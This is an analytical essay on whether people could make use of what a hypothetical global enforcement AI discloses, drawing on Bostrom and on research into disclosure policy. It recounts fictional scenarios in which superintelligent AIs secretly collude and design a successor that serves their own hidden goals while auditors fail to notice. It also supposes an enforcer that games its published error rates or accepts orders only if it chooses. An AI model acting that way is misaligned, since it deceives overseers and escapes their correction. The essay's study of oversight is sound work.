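# Whether anyone could use what an enforcement AI discloses

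## What would an enforcement AI publish, and what does it take to use it?

An enforcement AI is a hypothetical AI system that would detect and stop violations of a few global rules, such as a ban on invading other countries or on making a virus that could start a pandemic, and leave everything else to existing governments. The idea comes from a small philosophy and policy literature on how the world could stay safe once very destructive technologies are easy to obtain. An authority strong enough to enforce such rules everywhere could also do great harm, so people who take the idea seriously want some way to inspect the AI. The obvious things to inspect are its code, its records and mathematical proofs about its behaviour.

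Nobody has built an enforcement AI (from here on, the enforcer), so evidence about who could use what it publishes has to come from existing institutions that disclose information and from AI systems already in use.

### Where the idea comes from

The general concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and to control the major features of its domain. A world democracy would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Such a machine could work almost undetectably, as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing security and little else. A singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races that no state dares to leave on its own. The danger is that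 a bad singleton would escape the usual limits on bad government, since people would have nowhere to emigrate and no neighbouring state could overtake it or intervene.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom later gave a reason why the world might need something like this anyway. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless states can reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things and something can reliably stop states from doing them too. That would take very effective preventive policing and strong global governance. The argument supports using these powers only against acts that a very large supermajority condemns and to settle disputes that would devastate civilization if left unresolved. Bostrom doesn't say whether the powers would be worth having overall. In the paper's best-known illustration,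 everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, and human officers review whatever looks suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

Officers still make the decisions in that picture. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, proposes that an AI make them instead, and it is the closest existing proposal to the enforcer. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.) The name comes from the night-watchman state, the minimal government that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. The United States and China would sign a treaty centred on a superhuman AI that would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences. National police would still handle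 ordinary crime. The AI's mandate is broader than the name suggests, because it would also block premature claims to outer space and extortion in negotiations between countries.

Other proposals divide enforcement differently. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, proposes that each state's AI agents obey their instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. Many systems would then restrain themselves, with no central enforcer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty against superintelligence that leaves enforcement to states. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states could impose sanctions and, if other methods fail, carry out narrow cyber or military operations against offending facilities. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*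 (2025), argues that today's training methods do not produce AI agents that people could trust not to disempower humanity. Anyone who accepts that argument will want a great deal of evidence before letting an AI enforce a treaty.

### Why its proponents want it open

The night-watchman essay treats openness as a condition for building the system at all. Rival powers would first agree on a document listing the system's duties. They would then need enough transparency to assure them that its training followed that document and that nobody had planted a backdoor, a hidden way to take control. The author calls this an ideal and thinks a version about half as good is a reasonable hope, with the major powers trusting the process mostly but not entirely. The essay considers only those powers as readers, and they can hire specialists. It does not discuss whether anyone else could check the system.

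The arms-control precedent is similar. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on checking agreements about the use of computers, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The treaty survived without trust because each side could check the other. But those inspectors had equipment, a right to stand at the gate and a yes-or-no question to answer, and a file on a public server provides none of these.

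Bostrom also discusses the risk of abuse by insiders, in which a surveillance system built for good reasons falls into the hands of people who turn it against the public. The suggested safeguard is "structured transparency", under which the system runs only if several independent parties consent and each decision-maker sees only the information the decision requires. This is hard to reconcile with publishing everything, since it protects people partly by limiting what anyone can see.

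Two fictional scenarios show what inspection could miss. In *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, American and Chinese superintelligences agree to be replaced by a joint successor, Consensus-1, which they design themselves. International monitors watch it replace the old system on the American chips. The replacement is real, but the peace is a sham because Consensus-1 serves its two designers' goals. In a later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a system of the same name enforces an arms-control treaty while also carrying out a private deal among the AIs over the resources of space. Only the highest levels of the US government know about the deal. Auditors in the story have tamper-resistant devices for confirming that servers are not training new AI, but these devices cannot detect a second purpose.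 The stories carry no weight as evidence, but they set a standard for useful inspection, which must be able to catch a system that performs all its visible duties while pursuing another aim.

### Code, logs and proofs

Code, in the broad sense, is everything needed to rebuild the enforcer: the programs that run it, the programs and data used to train it, and the numerical parameters that training produced. In principle, a reader could learn from it how the enforcer is built, including which sensors feed it, which of its parts must agree before it acts and whether anyone has a privileged channel into it. But much of a trained system's behaviour depends on the parameters, which nobody can read the way they would read a program. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a law article on when automated decision-makers should have to disclose, argue that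 this difficulty is often overstated. Even for the most opaque systems, developers can disclose key design parameters and the characteristics of the training data. A reader would also need some assurance that the published code is the code actually running.

A log is a time-ordered record of what a system did. The enforcer's log might include what it observed and concluded, which approvals it obtained and which commands it sent. Readers could use one entry to understand a single case, or thousands to find a pattern. Cofone and Strandburg propose using a system's "error profile", the distribution of its mistakes across groups, as a warning sign that whoever runs it is not serving the public. Such figures give little help to people who want to cheat the system. For the enforcer, the profile would show how often it acted against harmless targets and whether it did so more often in some countries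 than in others. Before anyone can compute the profile, someone has to find out independently which actions were mistakes, because a log holds only what the system recorded.

Proofs could in principle show what the enforcer cannot do. A small program can verify every step of a machine-checked proof, and the proof covers every situation its mathematical model includes, even those that have never arisen. The night-watchman essay suggests dividing the system into a part that decides on actions, a part that verifies that they fall within the mandate, and a part that carries them out. A proof might establish that the last part never executes an order without the verifier's approval, but not that the approval was right. Any proof also depends on a specification, the precise statement of what the system is supposed to do, and doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. Weaker arguments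 can be mistaken for proofs. In *AI 2027*, a sceptic objects that the reassuring safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) come from the superintelligent AIs themselves and are not deductive proofs, and is told that of course they are not.

### Four tests and one laboratory

Publishing all this would make it available. Whether anyone could use it is a separate matter, and scientists have already had to think about the difference. The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report by Britain's national academy of sciences, holds that "mere disclosure of data has very little value per se". It asks that data meet four requirements:

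- accessible: people can readily find the data;
- intelligible: those who wish to scrutinise the data can understand them;
- assessable: recipients can judge what kind of claim they are reading and how competent and reliable its source is;
- usable: others can reuse the data, often for a different purpose.

Two of the report's cases show how much the usefulness of a disclosure depends on who reads it. In May 2011 a dangerous strain of *E. coli* broke out in Hamburg and went on to infect about 4,000 people. Scientists released a draft genome, and within a week specialists on four continents had filed two dozen analyses, in time to help contain the outbreak. In the other case, physicists in the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light and published their results in unusual detail. More than 200 papers tried to explain or debunk the finding, and many correctly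 pointed to the timing. The OPERA team then announced the likely causes, a faulty fibre-optic cable and a fault in a clock. Readers can use published results to work out where an error might be, but finding a bad cable takes someone with access to the equipment.

Now suppose the enforcer shuts down a private biology laboratory. It has concluded that the staff are assembling a virus that the pandemic rule forbids, so it disables the DNA synthesisers and locks the doors. An hour later it publishes the code that was running, the log of the case and a proof that no shutdown order can go out without the verifier's approval. The laboratory's director insists the work was for a vaccine.

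Even finding the material may be difficult. The Royal Society ties accessibility to who holds the data and who decides on access, and here the holder may be the very system under scrutiny. Publication can also conflict with the AI's mandate, because the best evidence against the laboratory may be a genetic sequence that could teach other people to make the virus. The Society accepts safety and security as legitimate limits on openness, so the public might never see the log entries that matter most to the director's case.

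Suppose the full log is available anyway. A virologist could follow the sequence data but not the code, and a software engineer the reverse. The director instead needs a statement of what the enforcer believed was happening and which observations led it to that belief. The Society recognises that intelligibility depends on the reader, and that reaching the wider public takes far more effort than reaching fellow specialists.

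Assessing the record is harder still, because a reader has to know whether "prohibited sequence present" is a measurement or an inference, how often the same sensor has raised a false alarm, and who supplied the sensor. The Royal Society concedes in a footnote that only an expert is likely to be able to judge whether a source is scientifically competent, and that everyone else, including scientists from other fields, has to rely on peer review. The enforcer writes the account of its own action, and that account has no peer reviewers unless somebody appoints them.

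To use the disclosure, an outside team might run the published code on the recorded inputs to see whether it reaches the same decision, and the director's lawyer might build an appeal on the log. The fourth test needs an addition here, because publishing a correction is often enough for a scientist who finds an error in published data, but a director who finds an error needs somebody with the power to reopen the laboratory. Audience capacity is the skill, time, tools and standing that readers need to understand a disclosure, judge it and act on it, so it includes a right to a hearing. Scholars of disclosure policy would add that the discloser has to respond, which completes what they call the action cycle.

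*An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of the group behind the report, notes that large-scale release of information usually cannot meet the four criteria, and that preparing research data properly costs between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding. The enforcer could presumably do much of the preparation itself at little cost, but its readers would then depend on its own explanations of its conduct.

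### Who would be reading

Geoffrey Boulton, who chaired the Royal Society's working group, told the Foundation for Science and Technology (2013) that intelligent openness "must be audience sensitive". Cofone and Strandburg similarly argue that the people an automated system judges, the public and commercial competitors want different information and would use it differently. An enforcement AI would have more kinds of reader than these three.

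| Reader | What they would want to find out about the shutdown | Where they would look |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Is the enforcer keeping to its few rules, and does it treat all countries alike? | Error rates and summaries of logs |
| The laboratory, and others it acts against | What does it think we did, on what evidence, and how do we contest it? | The log of the case |
| Governments | Is this the system we agreed to, and does a rival have a way in? | Code, specification, proofs |
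| Courts or treaty panels | Did the action fall within the mandate? | The log, read against the specification |
| Journalists | Has this happened before, and does the official account leave anything out? | Logs of many cases, and people who were there |
| Specialists | Is the biological evidence sound? Does the code do what its makers claim? Does the proved statement mean what people take it to mean? | Whichever material matches their training |
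| Other AI systems | Are there inconsistencies anywhere in the record, including places where no human would have time to look? | All of it |

A group building a virus would study the code and the logs to learn what the enforcer fails to notice. Cofone and Strandburg call the equivalent behaviour gaming, and they warn against taking a decision-maker's word that secrecy is necessary to prevent it, since the same secrecy can hide bias or poor work. They propose varying disclosure by audience and by stage. A court might see the genetic sequence while the public sees only how many laboratories were closed and how many reopened on appeal. This could keep instructions for making the virus from spreading, but most people would have to rely on the few who see the rest to be a critical audience, one both able and motivated to question what it reads.

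## When does public disclosure change what people do?

Finding a mistake in the enforcer's log would change nothing unless someone acted on it and the enforcer responded. Legislators have relied on a similar sequence for decades. They make companies publish unflattering facts about their products, hoping customers will go elsewhere and the companies will then improve. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil compared eighteen such policies and tried to explain why some worked and others didn't.

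The book calls this approach targeted transparency. A government requires organisations to publish standardised, comparable facts about particular products or practices for a defined purpose, such as reducing road deaths. Right-to-know laws are older and broader. They open up government in general so that citizens can hold officials to account. Publishing all of the enforcer's code and logs would be closer to a right-to-know law, while a yearly table of wrongful shutdowns by country would be targeted transparency. The book's evidence concerns targeted measures of this kind.

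### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues describe a chain of events that they call the action cycle. People notice and understand a disclosure, and some of them choose differently as a result. The disclosing organisation notices their choices, works out the reason and changes what it does. If all goes well, the change reduces the harm that legislators meant to address.

Rollover ratings influenced both car buyers and carmakers in America. In 2000, after a scandal over deadly rollovers, Congress required carmakers to tell buyers how likely each model was to roll over. The ratings ran from one star, for at least a 40 per cent chance of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash, to five stars, for 10 per cent or less. In 2001 thirty sport utility models had one or two stars and only one had four. By 2005 only one model had as few as two stars, and twenty-four had four. The ratings probably weren't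 the only cause, since the scandal had already alarmed buyers and manufacturers. But they let shoppers compare two cars in seconds, and carmakers could see the sales they lost.

People can also react in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. Suppose nutrition labels persuade shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, or to eat so many low-fat biscuits that the benefit disappears. In the book's terms, the labels have had an effect but have not been effective, because they haven't reduced heart disease as Congress intended.

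Whether the cycle starts depends largely on embeddedness, meaning how far the information fits into decisions that people already make. Few people go out of their way to study a disclosure. They use it if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they are deciding, and makes sense to them. A letter grade in a restaurant window meets all these conditions, but the safety sheets that American employers must provide on hazardous chemicals do not. Workers could understand only about 60 per cent of the information on the sheets, and in one sample only 51 per cent of sheets were even partly accurate in every section. A worker who understood everything might still have no other job to go to and no say in which chemicals the firm buys. Similarly, Fung and colleagues note that a hygiene grade is of little use in a town with one restaurant, although a C might persuade some people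 to eat at home.

Disclosers, too, respond only to reactions that affect their own goals, reach them through channels they already watch, and are clear enough to interpret. Executives of public companies follow the share price closely, so they soon learn what investors think of a bad financial report. A hospital may have no way of finding out that patients are worried about its error rate. A cereal company may blame a rival's advertising for falling sales of a sugary brand when shoppers have been reading the label.

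### Which policies worked

There was enough research for Fung and colleagues to rate eight of the eighteen policies.

| Policy | Fit with users' decisions | Fit with disclosers' decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company financial reports | High, with help from analysts and brokers | High | Highly effective |
| Restaurant hygiene grades, Los Angeles | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race, gender and income | Moderate to high, through community groups | Low day to day, high during mergers | Highly effective |
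| Nutrition labels | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
| Factories' toxic releases | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemical hazards | Low for workers, moderate for firms choosing suppliers | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Heart-surgery results, New York and Pennsylvania | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective, though New York's may be moderately effective |
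| Notice of plant closings and mass layoffs | Low | Low | Ineffective |

The pattern fits the theory, but the same people judged both how embedded each policy was and how well it worked, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been.

Mortgage disclosure succeeded even though few borrowers looked at the data. Community groups and bank regulators used the data to show that lenders were discriminating. Banks had little reason to care in an ordinary year. But when they wanted to merge, regulators checked whether they had been serving their communities, and the groups' objections could hinder the merger. Banks tended to improve their lending before they applied to merge.

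Plant-closing notices failed mainly because they came too late. The law gives workers sixty days' warning, but by then the company has decided and has little reason to reconsider.

In Pennsylvania, 87 per cent of cardiologists said that published death rates for heart surgery had little or no influence on where they referred patients, yet more than half of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the severely ill. In New York, death rates fell and hospitals with very poor ratings improved, although neither patients nor insurers seemed to be using the ratings. It seems that being measured in public can change an organisation's behaviour even when the intended readers pay no attention.

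### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their health-inspection results in the window, with an A for 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79 and the numerical score for anything lower. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but starting in January 1998 customers could see the results.

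Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), treated the new rule as a natural experiment. It arrived suddenly, inspectors came at random times, and cities within the county made the cards compulsory on different dates. During 1998, therefore, some restaurants had to post a card, some could choose whether to, and some were still waiting for their first one. Jin and Leslie modelled the score of restaurant *i* at time *t* as

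*h_it = α_i + β₁m_it + β₂v_it + γ₁c₁_t + γ₂c₂_t + ε_it*

Here *α_i* is the restaurant's own usual level, *m* equals 1 when posting is compulsory, *v* equals 1 when it is voluntary, *c₁* and *c₂* mark two changes in the scoring rules, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The average score rose from about 75 to 90 over the period, and the first rule change alone added about 8 points. After allowing for the rule changes, Jin and Leslie found that compulsory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent, and voluntary cards by 3.25 points.

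Sales-tax records show that, before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not move with its hygiene score. Once posting was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at A restaurants and 0.7 per cent at B restaurants, and fell by 1 per cent at C restaurants. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

Scores might also have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business. To check, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions and found that restaurant grade cards had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

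This was still the only large study of restaurant grading when the legal scholar Daniel Ho wrote *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten other places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so customers learned very little from the grade. In New York, which introduced letter grades in 2010, a restaurant's score one year poorly predicted its later cleanliness, apparently because the inspection rules were so complicated that inspectors applied them differently. Ho found no discernible health benefit there. Inspectors also spent time on grade disputes at low-risk restaurants when they could have been inspecting dangerous ones.

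In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the Los Angeles hospital records, added data on illnesses with mandatory reporting, and found that the 20 per cent fall did not hold up. An earlier version of the paper, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, describes hospital data from 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used a few years around the change. Ho and his colleagues also point to the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history. A return to normal after an outbreak can easily look like the effect of a policy that began at about the same time.

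If the hospital result does not hold, Jin and Leslie lose their best answer to the worry about lenient inspectors, and San Diego's grades suggest that the worry is reasonable. The evidence for the earlier steps in the cycle is better, though mixed. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a San Francisco experiment in which posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to the others, and an explicit warning reduced them by a further 9 per cent. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* found that New York restaurants complied better with the food-safety rules, but that there was almost no effect on their sales. So customers sometimes react to a grade, and restaurants try to get a good one, but it is much less certain that fewer people fall ill.

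### Factories that reacted without many readers

After a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress passed a law in 1986 requiring American manufacturers to report how much of each toxic chemical every factory released. These reports are collected in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. As soon as the reporting began, some large companies announced plans to cut their releases by as much as 90 per cent, and reported pollution fell substantially over the next decade. Regulators came to see the inventory as one of the federal government's most effective tools against pollution.

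Yet according to Fung and colleagues, most home buyers, job seekers and investors did not consider toxic releases when making decisions, and most advocacy groups did not build their strategies around them. One study found that the reports had a very small effect on house prices. The pressure on companies came from a much smaller group. Journalists covered the first figures nationally and share prices fell, while members of Congress and federal officials who already wanted stricter rules could now cite the figures. The law also required chief executives to sign their companies' reports, and some said this was the first time they had paid attention to their company's total releases.

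The size of the real decline is disputed. Some companies reported lower releases only because they had changed how they estimated or defined them, which researchers call paper reductions. Checks on the figures for lead and nitric acid found inaccuracies. Companies also replaced listed chemicals with others that were not necessarily less toxic. Even accurate reports were easy to misuse because they measured pounds of chemicals, not the danger to people nearby. Journalists who ranked the "worst" polluters by weight encouraged firms to reduce the weight of their releases. Fung and colleagues judge the disclosure "moderately effective" but do not estimate what share of the decline was genuine.

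Disclosure might therefore change an enforcer's behavior even if only a few people read it closely, provided they have some power over the enforcer. But the enforcer, like the factories, could also improve its reported numbers without improving its conduct. If readers watch its rate of wrongful shutdowns, the rate can fall because the enforcer makes fewer mistakes or because somebody narrows the definition of a mistake.

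### AI training data and the nutrition label

Several governments now apply the same idea to AI. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Supporters of such rules often describe them as nutrition labels for AI. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find the comparison discouraging because they think nutrition labels work badly. They describe three points at which a disclosure law can fail.

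A disclosure rule has a specification gap when the information it requires cannot achieve its stated aim. Under AB 2013, a novelist can learn that a model's training data includes copyrighted books. To find out whether it includes a particular novel, the novelist would need to query the data, which no current policy requires developers to allow. An auditor checking whether the data represents a whole population needs all of the data or a large random sample.

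Nutrition labels illustrate the enforcement gap, the difference between what the law requires and what anyone checks. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, Shen and colleagues report that when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, the labels on 48 per cent of products were wrong about vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers cannot sue over a false label under federal law, although competitors can. One competitor, a pomegranate juice maker, sued Coca-Cola over a juice label even though federal officials had investigated its own health claims.

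AB 2013 looks weaker still. It names no agency to enforce it, sets no standard format and does not discuss auditing. California's attorney general can probably sue under a general law on unfair competition, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, whereas fines under the European Union's AI Act can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Honest disclosure may also be the more expensive choice, since a developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives their authors grounds for a lawsuit. Outsiders cannot easily catch a false summary by testing the model, because a model may have been trained on a text without ever reproducing it, and it can sometimes reproduce a passage that was not in its training data.

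Even full and accurate disclosure may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may face more information than they can absorb, as home buyers do with the 50 different disclosure forms for federal home loans. They may have no better product to switch to, for example if every model that writes news well had to learn from copyrighted journalism. Companies may also comply in a way that defeats the purpose. When sesame became a required allergen on food labels, manufacturers began to list it more often, because they were less likely to be penalized for listing sesame that wasn't there than for omitting sesame that was.

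Shen and colleagues still want disclosure, but with a clear aim, a standard format, an agency with the resources to enforce it, and support for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret the results. They analyzed laws and earlier research, and AB 2013 was too new for them to measure its effects. Their criticism of its enforcement is the strongest part of the paper because it relies mostly on the text of the law.

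### Where the cycle would break for the enforcer

The director of the biology laboratory that the enforcer shut down has good reason to study the log, but most citizens have no reason to, because the enforcer's treatment of a distant laboratory does not affect any choice they will make that week. The log's regular readers would probably be a small number of organisations and officials with an ongoing interest in the subject, as with the mortgage data.

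Those readers cannot move out of a global enforcer's reach, whereas someone in a town with one restaurant can at least cook at home. Fung and colleagues distinguish between exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means trying to change things from inside. Individuals under such an enforcer have only voice, and they need somewhere to direct it.

Under Los Angeles's restaurant grading system, a single customer's complaint was enough to bring an inspector, and an owner unhappy with a grade could request a new inspection once a year for $161. In both cases, the inspector did not work for the restaurant. Complaints and appeals against the enforcer would similarly need to go to a body independent of it, with its own biologists, the right to enter the laboratory and the power to reopen it. That body would have to work quickly, because the log, like a plant-closing notice, appears after the decision.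 It would also need rules about which cases to hear first, or minor disputes could take up its staff's time, as grade disputes did in New York.

Voting is a weaker remedy. Citizens could elect a government that promised to challenge the enforcer, but voters weigh many issues, and that government would be only one party to the treaty. People in countries without free elections would lack even this remedy. Fung and colleagues note a similar problem in campaign finance, where candidates may have no way of learning that voters dislike their disclosed funding sources.

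The nearest thing to exit for a state would be withdrawing its consent. If withdrawal freed a state from the rules, any government planning to build a forbidden weapon would withdraw first, but if the rules still applied, withdrawal would be a protest with no practical effect. A treaty could avoid both problems by giving effect only to collective withdrawal, so that the enforcer must stop or accept changes once enough states object. Readers of the disclosures would then have to persuade governments, and a country whose laboratories suffered most from the enforcer's mistakes might never find enough allies.

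As the discloser, the enforcer might notice and understand complaints more easily than any restaurant, but it would be harder to give those complaints consequences. A restaurant can lose customers and a listed company can lose investors, but an enforcer has neither, and a fine would have little effect on it. Someone with authority over it would have to order the correction, or its designers would have to make it obey the appeal body. If it were as powerful as Bostrom's singleton, even an order would work only if the enforcer accepted it.

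Pressure to improve a published figure could also make the enforcer worse at its job. Pennsylvania's surgeons became warier of operating on the sickest patients once their patients' death rates were public. An enforcer under scrutiny for wrongful shutdowns might similarly hold back in ambiguous cases, and a competent group building a virus would try to make its work look ambiguous. Readers would need to know how many dangerous projects the enforcer missed as well as how many harmless ones it stopped, but the missed ones are much harder to count.

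States might be able to repair the cycle by borrowing from how bank mergers are approved. Community groups gained influence because banks periodically needed permission from a regulator who would look at their record. States could similarly let the enforcer's mandate expire every few years unless they voted to renew it. Unanswered complaints and high error rates would then matter on a known date, even if only a few organisations had read the logs. The vote would have force only if the states could switch the enforcer off themselves.

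## How much can readers take in?

A renewal vote would give some organisations a reason to read what the enforcer publishes, but their time to read it would still be limited. The legal scholars Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in a working paper (2010), and later in the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), that such limits defeat most disclosure laws. Critics accept many of the failures Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe but think the two generalise too far. Other researchers have measured reading directly by recording who opens a document and how long they keep it open.

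### Overload and accumulation

Overload happens when a single disclosure contains more than its reader can process. If a form is too long and complicated, people don't read it, or they read it but cannot analyse its contents. Even a short text can cause overload. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research on Miranda warnings, the statement of rights that American police give to suspects. The warnings average 96 words, but according to the research, a suspect is likely to process fewer than 75. Even with prompting, people who had not finished high school recalled only 55.8 per cent of the material.

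Accumulation happens when people receive more disclosures than they can attend to, even if each one is short. Every notice competes for attention with all the others and with the rest of a person's life. Legislators rarely see this problem because they consider one disclosure at a time. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, a later essay by the two scholars in The Regulatory Review, compares attention to a common pasture, where each lawmaker uses a little and nobody is responsible for the whole.

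Suppose the enforcer published a clear one-page account of every shutdown. No single page would overload anyone, but if there were forty shutdowns a day, a citizen who wanted to keep up would have to read forty pages every evening and would probably stop within a week.

Asking people what they want to know does not solve either problem, because they tend to ask for nearly everything. In one large study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, 76 per cent of patients wanted to hear about any adverse effect of a treatment, however rare. Yet when a Minnesota institute distributed a 16-page report comparing 38 health plans on 20 measures, consumers found it cumbersome.

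### Why a shorter form may not be enough

Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to the usual remedy, simplification, because "the complex isn't simple and can't easily be made so". Their main example is the annual percentage rate, which condenses the cost of a loan into one number. According to Bubb's *TMI?* (2015), a law professor's review of their book, the rate helps a borrower compare several thirty-year loans with fixed interest. It does not help the borrower decide whether to accept a penalty for early repayment in return for a cheaper loan, or whether to risk a variable rate. Legislators who shorten a form have no good rule for deciding what to remove, and may remove the one fact that somebody needed.

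Simple forms also tend to grow. Each new scandal creates pressure to disclose one more thing, and hardly anyone campaigns to take things out. In 1980 Congress passed a law to simplify the loan disclosures it had introduced in 1968. Decades later, after the financial crisis, reformers were again complaining that loan forms were too complicated.

Even a form that stays simple can fail if readers get too many other forms with it. After that crisis, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, used experiments to design better mortgage forms, which did well in its tests. But home buyers still had to read the rest of their paperwork, about 50 forms and often more than a hundred pages in all, and no agency has the authority to reduce the total.

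One treaty could govern everything the enforcer publishes, so its drafters could limit the total length. Readers would still have other demands on their time, and the drafters would still have to decide what to leave out. A statement that 97 per cent of shutdowns were justified might be enough for a citizen, but it would be useless to the director of the closed biology laboratory, who needs to know what went wrong in one case.

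### How far the argument reaches

Bubb agrees that disclosure often fails when it is supposed to help people deliberate, because people avoid deliberating. In one study, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose their treatment. In another, employees typically spent less than an hour choosing their retirement investments. But disclosure can also work on quick, intuitive judgement, pushing people one way without making them study anything. Bubb criticises that approach on other grounds, but points out that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main argument doesn't apply to it. They would start from a presumption against disclosures, while Bubb would test each one and keep those that work.

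A quick signal, such as a red light beside the enforcer's name, might alarm people effectively. It would still be a weak check on the enforcer, because somebody would first have to read the evidence and decide when to switch it on.

Most contributors to *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a series of essays on the book in The Regulatory Review, defended at least some disclosure. Ginger Jin, who co-wrote the Los Angeles restaurant study, objected in The Regulatory Review that the book assumes disclosure can work only if consumers use it. After Medicare, the American health programme, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at centres with poor ratings, although the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers. Water customers could do little to change their supply, but when large utilities had to tell them about contaminants, the utilities' violations fell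 by 30 to 44 per cent and their more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

The water utilities resemble the enforcer more than restaurants do, because the utilities' customers cannot easily leave. But a utility can commit a violation only where a legal limit already exists, so the result shows that publicity can strengthen existing rules but does not show what it could do without them.

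Eric Orts, also in The Regulatory Review, cites energy-efficiency labels, fuel-economy figures and greenhouse-gas reports as successes that the book ignores. Orts adds that the book confuses disclosures that governments require with contract terms that private lawyers write to protect a company, such as those for Apple's iTunes. In *Information Overload and Mandatory Securities Regulation Disclosure*, the former securities commissioner Paredes (2015) wants regulators to streamline company filings and sees no good reason for them to wait.

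In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Lauren Willis agrees with the book that disclosure has failed, but argues that it overlooks the underlying problem, which is laws that let a company bind customers to almost anything it has disclosed. Similarly, disclosing an enforcement AI's dangerous power in advance would not make that power acceptable. A firm limit on what the AI may do would protect even people who never open its logs, provided the limit holds, just as a ban on an unfair term protects people who never read the contract.

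Ben-Shahar and Schneider answered that a few modest successes do not outweigh so many failures. But their *Response to Disclosurites*, in The Regulatory Review, criticizes only rules that make one party to a transaction inform the other so that the other can decide well. It excludes reports that companies make to government agencies, such as emissions reports to environmental regulators. Their criticism therefore does not weaken much of the case for an open enforcer, since reports to a treaty panel with its own staff would be closer to reports to an agency. Their evidence is much more damaging to any plan that relies on ordinary citizens reading case reports in their spare time.

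### Counting the readers

Economists have argued that it may not matter if most people skip the small print, because sellers will offer everyone good terms if enough careful buyers read contracts and reject bad ones. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tested whether this informed minority exists by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it.

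The 2009 working paper by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, based on fewer companies, explains the method in detail. A research firm recruited a representative panel of American households and recorded every web page they visited. The team chose companies that made the licence available but did not force buyers to click through it, and counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for more than one second as a reader. Even by this generous count, people opened a licence in only 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers. They spent a median of 29 seconds on it, but an average licence of about 2,300 words takes eight to ten minutes to read. A well-known example in the theoretical literature requires 20 to 30 per cent of buyers to be informed.

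These shoppers had little at stake. The median price of a company's main product was $64, and most buyers never end up in a dispute over a licence. The data cannot show how carefully someone would read the same licence after the software had destroyed a firm's records. They also do not capture what buyers learn from friends or earlier purchases.

The theory also depends on sellers being unable to tell careful buyers from careless ones. If the enforcer knew which laboratories had lawyers studying its logs, it could handle their cases carefully and make more mistakes in others. A few careful readers would protect everyone else only if they examined cases other than their own, or if the enforcer could not predict which cases they would examine.

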